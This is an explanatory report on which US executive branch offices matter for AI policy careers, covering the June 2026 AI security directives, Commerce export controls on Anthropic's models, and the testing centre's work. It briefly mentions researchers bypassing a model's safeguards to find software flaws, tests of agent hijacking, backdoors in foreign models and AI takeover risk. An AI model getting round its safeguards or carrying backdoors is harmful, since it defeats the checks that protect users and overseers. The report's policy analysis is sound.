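# Which US executive branch agencies matter for AI policy careers

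## How career guides judge which agencies matter

The US executive branch carries out federal law. About three million people work in it under the president, and no single office runs its AI policy. One bureau decides which advanced chips American firms may sell abroad. The military funds and deploys autonomous weapons, and another agency investigates companies that make deceptive claims about their AI products. Several nonprofits publish guides to help people who want to work on AI policy choose among such places.

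### How the executive branch fits together

The Executive Office of the President (EOP) is at the top. It is the group of White House offices that advise the president and coordinate the departments. People usually mean the EOP when they say "the White House", according to a former White House AI adviser in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What It's Like to Work at the White House*. The EOP has about 2,000 staff in more than 20 offices, according to *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with social impact. One of those offices, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), prepares the president's budget. In April 2025, its director, Russell Vought, sent every department and agency head a memorandum on adopting AI, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*.

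Fifteen departments sit below the EOP, and the head of each is a member of the Cabinet. Among them, the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025, funds autonomous weapons. 80,000 Hours estimates that the federal government spent about $11 billion on autonomous military applications in 2024.

Bureaus within departments do much of the specialised work. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), for example, runs export controls, the rules on which goods, software and technology may go to which foreign buyers. Independent agencies are outside the fifteen departments. One of them, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), enforces consumer protection and competition law and has investigated companies over false "AI-powered" claims.

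Career civil servants and political appointees staff these agencies. Civil servants are nonpartisan and normally stay when the president changes, while appointees come in to carry out an administration's programme and normally leave with it. By 80,000 Hours' figures, the executive branch has roughly 4,000 appointee positions, or about one job in 750. The share is closer to one in ten in the Executive Office of the President (EOP). Many jobs in both groups also require a security clearance, which is official permission to see classified information. The government grants one only after a background investigation that can take more than a year.

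Presidents steer agencies through directives, which are executive orders or national security memoranda that tell agencies what to do within existing law. Orders commonly include a clause limiting them to applicable law and available appropriations, as the texts reproduced by CustomsMobile show. A president can therefore give an office a new task quickly, but cannot give it money that Congress has not appropriated.

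### Formal and informal power

The guides judge an office mainly by its power, which can be formal or informal. Formal power is authority, granted by a law or a presidential directive, to make or enforce rules, spend money or make binding decisions. Informal power is influence through coordination, expertise, agenda-setting or closeness to the people who decide. 80,000 Hours suggests that job seekers ask, "Does this place control money or relevant rules directly?" and, if it doesn't, whether it can reliably influence the places that do.

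The FTC meets the first criterion. Its authority comes mainly from the FTC, Clayton and Sherman Acts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *US Federal Agencies*, a map of federal AI work. To stop a merger or a monopolist's conduct, lawyers in the agency's Bureau of Competition can go to federal court or to the FTC's own administrative law judges. The company has to respond even if it disagrees with the FTC.

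In an example from 80,000 Hours, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the president's chief advisory body on science, brought agencies together to work on frameworks for managing AI risk and methods for evaluating AI systems. OSTP controlled none of the funding, but by setting the agenda it helped shape how the agencies used theirs. It also borrows some of its staff from other agencies. In spring 2025 it advertised a post, *Policy Advisor (Detail Opportunity)* (2025), that was open only to current federal employees, on "detail", meaning a temporary loan from their home agency. If agencies disagree with such an adviser, the adviser can do little more than argue with them or appeal to somebody closer to the president.

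The distinction works, at least for these two. It is less clear when an office has legal authority but the White House decides how to use it, as with chip exports. President Biden expanded restrictions on particular Chinese firms into controls on whole categories of advanced chips, and President Trump rolled back the broad controls in 2025. The legal authority stayed at Commerce throughout. Someone at its Bureau of Industry and Security would have worked on the details of both policies without choosing either.

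Informal power is also much harder to check from outside than an office's statutes and budget, which anyone can look up. 80,000 Hours suggests talking to people in the field or taking jobs with a wide view of government to find out whom the president's staff listen to.

### The 80,000 Hours guide

80,000 Hours published its guide on November 17, 2025. It has revised the guide at least once since then, as the current version covers a New York law from January 2026. The guide's stated aim is to help readers improve the trajectory of AI and reduce catastrophic risks. It gives five heuristics for choosing where to work.

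80,000 Hours tells newcomers to put career capital ahead of how much a job involves AI. Career capital is the knowledge, contacts and credibility that make a person more useful in later jobs. An intern in Congress spends much of the day answering phones, but may still gain more than someone in a narrow AI job, because the intern sees how policy gets passed and meets the people who get it passed. The guide suggests asking whom you would meet in a job, what you would learn, which skills you would build and how strong a credential you would leave with.

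The next step is to work backwards from the issues that seem most important. The Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *The US AI policy landscape* has a grid for this that lists inputs to AI (data, compute, talent and so on), applications such as cyber operations, and policy levers such as testing, research funding and export controls. For a reader who fears AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control, the suggested levers are safety evaluations before companies deploy powerful systems, or research funding to make those systems more secure. The reader then looks for offices that run such evaluations or fund such research. For a reader who fears catastrophic misuse, the suggested levers are liability rules and insurance. Those are mainly matters for legislatures, so the method can lead a reader to work outside the executive branch.

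The third heuristic, finding levers of influence, is the test of formal and informal power. The fourth concerns "policy windows", the short periods when an issue suddenly reaches the agenda and change becomes possible. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act six weeks after the September 11, 2001 attacks, but took nine years to restrict cigarette advertising after the Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer. The timing varies so much that nobody can plan a career around a window. The practical advice is to build expertise and contacts beforehand, and to skip long degrees if the key decisions look likely within three to five years. This is in tension with the advice to build career capital patiently. 80,000 Hours mostly recommends patience, except for readers who are confident that AI with human-level general abilities will arrive very soon.

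The last criterion is personal fit. White House jobs suit people who can stand long hours and constant interruption, while agency jobs often reward technical knowledge and patience with bureaucracy. 80,000 Hours' newsletter summary, *Many AI policy careers won’t matter* (2026), adds that technical expertise counts for more in agencies and think tanks than in most congressional jobs.

Only the second and third of these help much in judging whether an *office* matters. The others concern the person, the timing and what the job leads to. That is reasonable in career advice, but it means a high place on the lists partly reflects how good a job is for someone's career. 80,000 Hours, for example, says it bases its White House choices on past influence over technology policy, overall power and potential for career capital.

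The guide names five White House offices. *AI policy in the US government*, a 2026 career review by 80,000 Hours, gives the clearest statement of which departments matter, and it also names five.

| Choice | What it does |
|---|---|
| White House Office | Houses the president's senior advisers |
| Office of Management and Budget | Prepares the president's budget and reviews agency regulations |
| National Security Council | Coordinates national security policy across agencies |
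| Office of Science and Technology Policy | Advises the president on science and technology |
| Office of the Vice President | Supports the vice president |
| Commerce | Runs export controls and, through its standards agency NIST, AI testing |
| War (listed as Defense) | Funds, buys and deploys military AI |
| Energy | Oversees national laboratories with major supercomputers |
| State | Handles AI diplomacy |
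| Intelligence community | Collects and analyses intelligence, including on AI abroad |

80,000 Hours has reservations about two entries. It admits to "cheating a bit" by counting the intelligence community, a network of 18 agencies and military services, as a department. On Defense, it warns in its career review of "significant potential for harm" and notes that it has recommended few jobs there.

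### Two other guides

Emerging Tech Policy Careers is a free website from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit. According to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Horizon tries to connect technical experts with a government that needs them, partly by placing fellows in federal offices. The website covers emerging technology in general, so biosecurity gets about as much space as AI.

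Its agency profiles typically explain what the agency does and how it is organised, cover recent AI developments, identify the offices that work on AI, and end with how to get a job there. A separate guide to AI policy in the executive branch uses chip export controls as a case study of how agencies coordinate. It also has a guide to researching agencies and offices for oneself, which *Additional resources on US policy careers*, a post for the effective altruism community, recommends. Readers new to the executive branch should probably start here.

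The executive branch guide dates from January 30, 2025, ten days into President Trump's second term, according to the narrated editions collected in Horizon Institute for Public Service's *US Federal Agency Profiles*. The Defense profile is from August 2024 and the Homeland Security profile from March 2024. They remain good on structure, but their age makes them unreliable on who is in charge.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, built its map for a different purpose. The map gives little career advice and refers readers to Emerging Tech Policy Careers for the general structure of departments. For each office it lists leaders, programmes, budget and, where possible, legal authority. Legal authority is the most useful of these because it shows whether an office's power comes from Congress or from a president. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure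 Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber defence agency, gets its authority from a 2018 statute. The US AI Safety Institute, the testing centre that later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), got its authority from an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

The budget figures are not a reliable measure of influence on policy. At Homeland Security, for example, the Institute lists a 2025 request of $3.0 billion for CISA and only $1.1 million for the division that develops the department's policy on cyber and technology risk. The map covers only four departments (Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security and State) and three independent agencies, so it leaves out the White House and the Department of War. The map still names Lina Khan, President Biden's choice, as chair of the FTC, although the Institute describes it as regularly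 updated.

The three publishers' opinions are not independent, because 80,000 Hours and the Future of Life Institute both refer readers to Horizon, and Horizon has fellowships to fill in the offices it describes.

### How well the rankings hold up

80,000 Hours calls its lists best guesses and warns that changes in politics, public opinion or AI itself could reorder them. Some reordering came within seven months. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order on AI security that gave a leading role to the Treasury, which is not among the five listed departments. Few observers would have predicted this six months earlier, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a survey from that month. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which is not among the five listed White House offices, reportedly led much of the drafting. The lists did better on defence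 and intelligence, because the president gave a central role to the National Security Agency, which belongs to both the Department of War and the intelligence community.

In the autumn, another order told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, and the president picked Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*. None of the three guides predicted either change, but the career review warns that advice about particular agencies ages quickly and that readers should not rely on any single source, including the review itself.

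The other limitation, which updating would not remove, is that the rankings depend on the publisher's concerns. 80,000 Hours has been open about this for years. Its *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised in 2023) urged a significant number of people to build expertise on AI's long-term effects and potentially catastrophic risks. A reader with other concerns can use the same method and get a different list.

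Someone who cares most about protecting consumers from AI products that deceive or harm them would rank the FTC first, because the relevant tools are investigations, lawsuits and rules about commercial conduct. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the law on investments, would move up too. 80,000 Hours uses the FTC as an example of formal power but does not include it among the five departments. The FTC isn't strictly a department, but neither is the intelligence community, which the guide does include.

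BIS ranks much lower for this reader, because its export controls determine which foreign buyers get American chips and don't help an American customer misled by a chatbot. The National Security Council also ranks lower, for much the same reason. Commerce's AI testing centre ranks somewhere in the middle, since its staff measure both the reliability of AI models and the dangers that concern national security officials. OMB's rank hardly changes. It matters to both readers because it prepares the president's budget request and reviews regulations across many fields.

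*Don't say "I want to work in AI policy"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests choosing a stage of the policy process as well as an agency, because thinking up a policy, drafting it, persuading officials to support it and enforcing it take different skills. At the FTC, for example, a litigator would look for work in the bureaus that bring cases, while an engineer would do better in the Office of Technology, which the agency launched in 2023 to give its investigators technical help.

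## White House offices and the agencies they assign to AI security

Most White House offices draft directives, get agencies to agree and review what the agencies produce, while departments usually run the programmes and enforce the rules. Two directives on AI security that President Trump signed in June 2026 illustrate this division, because each specifies which official does what.

### What each White House office can do

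Under the June directives, Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), has a say in how agencies measure AI models' cyber capabilities. He also co-leads a plan to get national security agencies enough computing power for advanced AI, but only a department can buy the computers, with money from Congress.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has more influence because of its role in budgets and regulation. In June the president told it to look for existing grant money that could fund AI tools for finding software flaws. It also co-leads work on the computing plan and a policy for AI in national security systems, the networks that carry classified and military work. OMB can direct money that Congress has already approved, but only to purposes the law allows.

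The National Security Council (NSC) would once have been an obvious place to write an order on AI security, but press reports suggest that its cyber staff were not central to drafting this one, according to Horizon's June survey. The order gives the council no task of its own, although CISA must consult the national security adviser about its cyber defence directives. The second directive gives a bigger role to Marco Rubio, who in June was both national security adviser and Secretary of State. It has him review a joint AI security strategy before publication.

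The Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly led much of the drafting of the order. Agencies must consult the director on almost everything in the order, but the office leads none of its tasks, so its influence after the signing depended on whether other agencies took its advice. The office has only a few dozen staff, and some who worked on AI left around the time of the order.

The chief of staff and the vice president have even less formal authority over AI, but they are close to the president. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, joined meetings with the AI company Anthropic about its model Mythos, whose cyber capabilities had alarmed officials. She reportedly pushed for the order's voluntary approach. Neither directive gives the vice president's office a task, but in April JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of major AI and technology companies about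 the security of their models. In September Vance publicly praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

People outside these offices can also influence policy. David Sacks, formerly the administration's AI and crypto "czar", now co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers. He reportedly stepped in to delay an earlier version of the June order. Looking up which office has to review a document won't tell a job seeker who else could stop it.

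### The order of June 2, 2026

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs agencies to build a classified benchmark for testing AI models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework through which developers can share models before release. It also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of fixes.

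Under the framework, a developer asks the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model", the order's term for a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The agencies test the model, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, decides whether it qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together, and they might include operators of critical infrastructure. The public launch can come after the release to partners.

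An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

| Task | Who leads or decides | Whom they must consult | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark and voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), OSTP's director, NIST | August 1 |
| Designating covered frontier models | NSA director | National Cyber Director, OSTP's director, CISA's director | No fixed date |
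| Vulnerability clearinghouse | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA, CISA | July 2 |
| Directives on civilian agencies' cyber defence | CISA | OMB, national security adviser, National Cyber Director | July 2 |

An agency that has to consult others must ask for their views but does not have to follow them. NIST, the standards agency at Commerce, is therefore in a weak position on the benchmark, even though its own testing centre evaluates AI models. Treasury's lead on the clearinghouse is slightly less clear than the table suggests, because the commas in the sentence that creates the clearinghouse make it ambiguous. *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight* (Austin and Barsky, 2026), a law firm's briefing, treats the clearinghouse as a joint task for Treasury, the NSA and CISA. Horizon reads it as Treasury's job, in consultation with the other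 two.

None of this lets the government stop a release. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. A developer can ignore the framework and release its model anyway, and the NSA director's designation puts no legal duty on a company that stays out. Austin and Barsky expect customers, policymakers and business partners to press developers to take part. This informal pressure could matter a good deal, but it will be weaker on a company that doesn't sell to the government or to banks.

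CISA has the only clearly compulsory tool, the Binding Operational Directive, which every civilian federal agency must obey but private companies need not. CISA has already issued one under the order, BOD 26-04, which requires agencies to deal with the highest-risk vulnerabilities within three days.

It is uncertain whether the agencies finished the framework, the benchmark or the clearinghouse on time. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives August 1, 2026 as the due date for the framework. The benchmark is classified, so the agencies could have finished it without announcing it.

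### The memorandum of June 5

Three days after the order, the president signed a companion directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It covers AI that the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies use. It replaces a memorandum from President Biden and directs agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers.

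| Main task | Who leads | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Policy for AI in national security systems | OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems | 90 days |
| Plan for computing power | OSTP's director and OMB | 90 days |
| New version of the rules on autonomous weapons | Secretary of War | 90 days |
| Partnerships to protect companies' AI from theft and attack | War, Energy, the intelligence director and the NSA | 120 days |
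| Joint strategy for AI risk and security | Intelligence director, War and the NSA | 120 days |
| Standard methods for testing AI | War (through the NSA) and the intelligence director | 120 days |
| Reserve of outside AI experts | Office of Personnel Management | 120 days |

The deadlines fell in early September and early October. Energy also has to apply AI to national security missions, State has to work out how to engage allies on threats from foreign AI, and Commerce has no task.

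The memorandum's strongest provision concerns contracts, where agencies have formal power because they can stop spending their own money. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. If a company repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies, the responsible agency heads must end its contracts as far as the law permits. They can grant exceptions of up to a year, but must report each one to OSTP's director and the national security adviser within 30 days.

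The background to the memorandum is a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which Nguyen and Horowitz describe in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* for the Council on Foreign Relations. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon, which wanted the model for "all lawful purposes", declared the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, argues that the memorandum settles who controls a system after delivery but not who decides what counts as lawful use.

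Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity between NSPM-11 and the Biden memorandum than the White House admits. Both make human commanders responsible for how the military uses AI. He mainly questions whether this White House will respect the checks that this accountability depends on. Nguyen wants Congress to put the main provisions into law and fund independent evaluation. Without a statute, the next president could replace NSPM-11 as easily as President Trump replaced the Biden memorandum.

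### Treasury, the NSA and CISA as employers

Horizon says some agencies with important roles in the two directives have at most a handful of full-time AI staff. One more expert could noticeably expand what such an office can do. Horizon places fellows in these jobs, so it has a reason to stress the need, but the shortage is plausible because some of the work is new.

Treasury is the hardest of the three to aim for, because there is little public information on which office leads its AI security work. The most likely is the Office of Cybersecurity and Critical Infrastructure Protection. Its staff already share information about cyber threats with financial firms and coordinate responses to incidents, which is similar to the work the clearinghouse requires. The AI Transformation Office, set up in 2025, mainly handles Treasury's own use of AI. But its head, Paras Malik, is also a counsellor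 to Bessent and may have more influence than the office's remit suggests. The chief information officer's staff could build the clearinghouse's technical systems. Some of Treasury's work is unclassified, so a newcomer may be able to start without a clearance.

The most relevant NSA office is the AI Security Center, part of the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with defence contractors and technology companies. The AI Security Center's staff reportedly help Commerce's testing centre with evaluations and supply expertise to a study of how to run commercial AI models safely on the most highly classified systems. NSA jobs generally require a full clearance, often at the top secret level with a polygraph test, so somebody who applies in December 2026 without one might not start until 2028. That is a serious drawback for anyone who thinks the next year or two will be decisive.

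By June 2026, CISA had lost about a third of its staff within a year and was on its third acting director, with no recent director confirmed by the Senate. Its Cybersecurity Division runs the agency's operational defence work and a partnership with leading AI companies. Its National Risk Management Center assesses the risks of AI to critical infrastructure such as power and water. A new expert would have an unusual opportunity to contribute at either, but would have fewer experienced colleagues to learn from, and priorities could change with the next director. CISA therefore seems a better choice for an experienced specialist than for someone in their first government job.

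### What Treasury's rise says about the rankings

Treasury's traditional job in this field is to help protect the banking and finance sector. It had very little to do with AI policy before Anthropic announced Mythos. On the day of the announcement, Bessent called in the chief executives of the largest banks, and he later described the model's capabilities as a "step function change". He also reportedly pushed for faster action to protect critical infrastructure outside finance. About two months later, the president put Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse.

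80,000 Hours left Treasury off its list, which is understandable because the department controlled few rules about AI at the time. Treasury's role grew out of one model and one secretary's reaction to it, neither of which an organisation chart would have shown.

Commerce is a better test of the guides. The June directives gave it almost nothing, so its place on the list looked like a mistake. Within weeks, though, the department became central to the debate again when it used export controls to restrict foreign access to a particular frontier model, which it already had the legal authority to do. The guides therefore predicted the president's preferences poorly but were rather better at identifying departments with lasting powers of their own.

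Treasury's new role has no such protection. A later order could move the clearinghouse, and a secretary with less interest in AI could neglect it. Somebody who wants to work at Treasury should probably choose the office that protects the financial sector, since banks will need its help whoever leads on AI.

### Whether Treasury and the NSA are the right homes

OpenAI and others in the industry argue that a civilian agency should evaluate frontier models. They have pushed to keep the job at the Commerce Department's testing centre, which was called CAISI in June and is now called CAISSI. It already has voluntary agreements with the leading developers, and its mandate covers biological as well as cyber risks. OpenAI has a stake in who tests its models, but there is good reason to worry about secrecy. As Austin and Barsky point out, a classified benchmark makes it hard for developers to know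 what would trigger the government's interest. Outside researchers would also struggle to check whether the tests measure the right things.

The case for the NSA is that it has some of the government's strongest technical staff in cyber operations, the skill the benchmark measures in AI models. It can also use classified knowledge of how foreign hackers work, which a public benchmark would have to leave out.

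The case for Treasury is that banks are obvious targets and already deal with the department. Those relationships would help a voluntary clearinghouse, which only works if companies are willing to report their weaknesses. They matter much less for testing models, where Treasury has no comparable record. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* offers a broader explanation for the choice of agencies: the administration is governing AI mainly through cybersecurity, national security, infrastructure and procurement. If so, it makes sense to turn to agencies that already work in those areas.

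The argument for the NSA seems stronger on cyber capabilities, provided someone independent can check its work. But the arrangement fits other dangers poorly. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, expects AI to have a "Mythos moment" in biology soon. Many experts doubt this, partly because biology requires slow laboratory work. If Ball is right, neither Treasury nor the NSA would be a natural leader, and the government would need to turn to offices that know about disease and biological weapons.

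### The Super Intelligence Force and the FTC

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On October 4, the president announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI.

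Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs President Trump's AI task force. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the secretary of war, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and David Sacks as members.

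The Force reports to the president and Wiles, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new Super Intelligence* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune. It has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to complete a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the federal government's responsibilities. It is unclear whether the Force will continue after that.

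The accord listed four commitments without dates, and the Force has since got the companies to agree to some deadlines. The White House published these after a meeting on December 3, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets them out. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company can meet the December 31 deadline before any auditing is done.

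The Force can call the companies in, press them to commit to dates and embarrass those that fall behind. That pressure is hard to ignore because the Force has direct access to the president. But nothing announced so far lets it make rules, fine a company or spend its own money, and the pledges remain voluntary. Job seekers can't easily seek jobs on the Force itself. Its leaders all have other jobs, so people in their home agencies probably do much of the staff work.

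Those agencies do have their own powers, and the FTC, for instance, can bring a case without asking the Force. If a company told customers that an outside auditor had checked its models when none had, the FTC could pursue that as deception, provided the claim mattered to the people who relied on it. It could not punish a company merely for missing a voluntary deadline, and it has no general power to approve AI models before release. Ferguson's two roles could also conflict, because he helps to win the companies' cooperation as vice chair but may have to investigate them as FTC chairman.

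## Commerce, War, Energy and State: legal powers, budgets and expertise

The June directives gave new work to Treasury and the NSA, but most of the government's older powers over AI stayed in the same departments. Commerce can forbid exports. The Department of War buys military AI and pays for research on it, Energy has supercomputers and weapons scientists, and State deals with allies.

### Commerce: the Bureau of Industry and Security

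BIS gets its power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The act covers "dual-use" goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. Unlike earlier export control laws, it has no expiry date. BIS writes the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations, and can fine companies that break them.

An American company that wants to sell advanced AI chips to a buyer in a country for which the rules require a licence applies to BIS, where licensing officers and engineers assess what the chips can do and who is likely to use them. The Departments of State, War and Energy may also review the application under Executive Order 12981 (1995, available on GovInfo). If they disagree with Commerce, the case goes to the Operating Committee for Export Policy. A department that loses there can appeal to more senior officials and eventually to the president. Someone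 who wants to work on chip exports could therefore do so at any of the four departments.

A statute grants the power to require a licence, but the other departments' right to review one comes mainly from the 1995 order. ECRA contains only a "sense of Congress" that licensing should follow the order, and that provision doesn't bind a president.

BIS is small for what it does. Congress gave it $235 million for fiscal 2026, and the administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027 (Torres 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). James (2026) calculates in *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* that the same budget would cut Commerce as a whole by 12.4 percent. BIS may not get as much as the administration requested. For 2026, it asked for $303 million (Bureau of Industry and Security 2025, *BIS FY2026 Congressional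 Budget Submission*) and got about three-quarters of that.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress in July that the bureau's enforcement staff had more cases than they could handle. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) asked to increase the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669, and its officials abroad from 25 to 65. The unit's agents helped obtain an indictment of three people over a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers with advanced chips through Southeast Asia. BIS's fines rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. BIS does seem to need more staff, though GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the bureau had no long-term plan for how many people it needs.

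An agency's legal power doesn't give its staff the final decision. In November, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals of one of Nvidia's AI chips. House committee records show that BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records are labelled "Approved, not shipped", so they don't show that any chips arrived.

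### Export controls on a frontier model

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities.

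On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports and takes effect without a public rule. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Nvidia received one in 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). The letter to Anthropic was far broader, covering every foreign person in the world, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

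The controls lasted 18 days. On June 26, Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and on June 30 the government lifted the controls on both models. Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Staff at Commerce's testing centre tried out the old and new safeguards. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important models and to provide computing power for testing them.

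It is hard to tell whether the letter was justified. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including competitors', could identify the same vulnerabilities. If so, the controls did little for security, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Commerce never published its reasoning, and even after the restrictions were lifted it was unclear which changes had satisfied the department, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

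The legal basis is also doubtful. The letter relied on ECRA's provision for interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that BIS issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that did not treat remote use of software as an export. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think BIS lacks that power now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, but now that the controls are gone, a court may never decide whether it was lawful.

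Even so, Anthropic complied with the letter at once. The June 2 order had disclaimed mandatory licensing, but ten days later Commerce used a different law to require a licence. Later that month, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers at the government's request. It likely took the request seriously after seeing its competitor's product become unavailable overnight.

In November BIS took a more conventional approach to remote access by controlling the chips. It issued an interim final rule, which an agency can bring into force before it has finished considering public comments. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under US arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip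 Exports* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that lists the five as Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. The aim is to stop Chinese customers from renting computing power there. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang.

### Commerce: the AI testing centre

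CAISI has no power to forbid anything or to make companies sign testing agreements, so its staff can test the most capable models only when developers agree. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The Biden administration created the centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Lutnick restructured it and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the House Science Committee (2026). After the president's September 2026 order on terminology, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The second change seems to be mostly to the name. The president's AI Action Plan had given the centre seventeen tasks, and NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes them as still relevant.

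No statute appears to establish CAISI. NIST traces the centre's role to a designation by Lutnick and to the Action Plan. Congress has given NIST some work on AI, including a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, but that doesn't protect the centre. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for a law to make it a permanent part of NIST, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication.

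| Team | Main work |
|---|---|
| Agent Security | Tests whether attackers can hijack or manipulate AI agents, and writes security guidance |
| Applied Systems | Measures how AI performs in real workplaces, and checks whether benchmarks measure what they should |
| Chem/Bio | Evaluates models' chemical and biological capabilities |
| Cyber | Evaluates models' ability to find and exploit software flaws |
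| Frontier Assessment | Compares American and foreign models, and works with developers before release |
| Partnerships | Manages agreements with companies and universities, and helps to develop voluntary standards |

The centre leads the government's *unclassified* evaluations of AI capabilities that could threaten national security, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It also looks for backdoors in foreign models and represents American interests against foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome. That last role is odd for a testing laboratory and could make foreign governments more suspicious of its technical findings.

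Its leadership has been unstable. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, became director in April 2026 after the White House dropped Collin Burns. Fall resigned about three months later. Axios quoted a Commerce official who said the appointment had been temporary from the start. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director, and Commerce said it expected to name a permanent director within weeks.

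The White House has also taken more control of the work. In June, officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises. Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to the National Cyber Director and OSTP's director about the reports (Budd, 2026). The pause was apparently partial or short, because the centre's website has since listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16.

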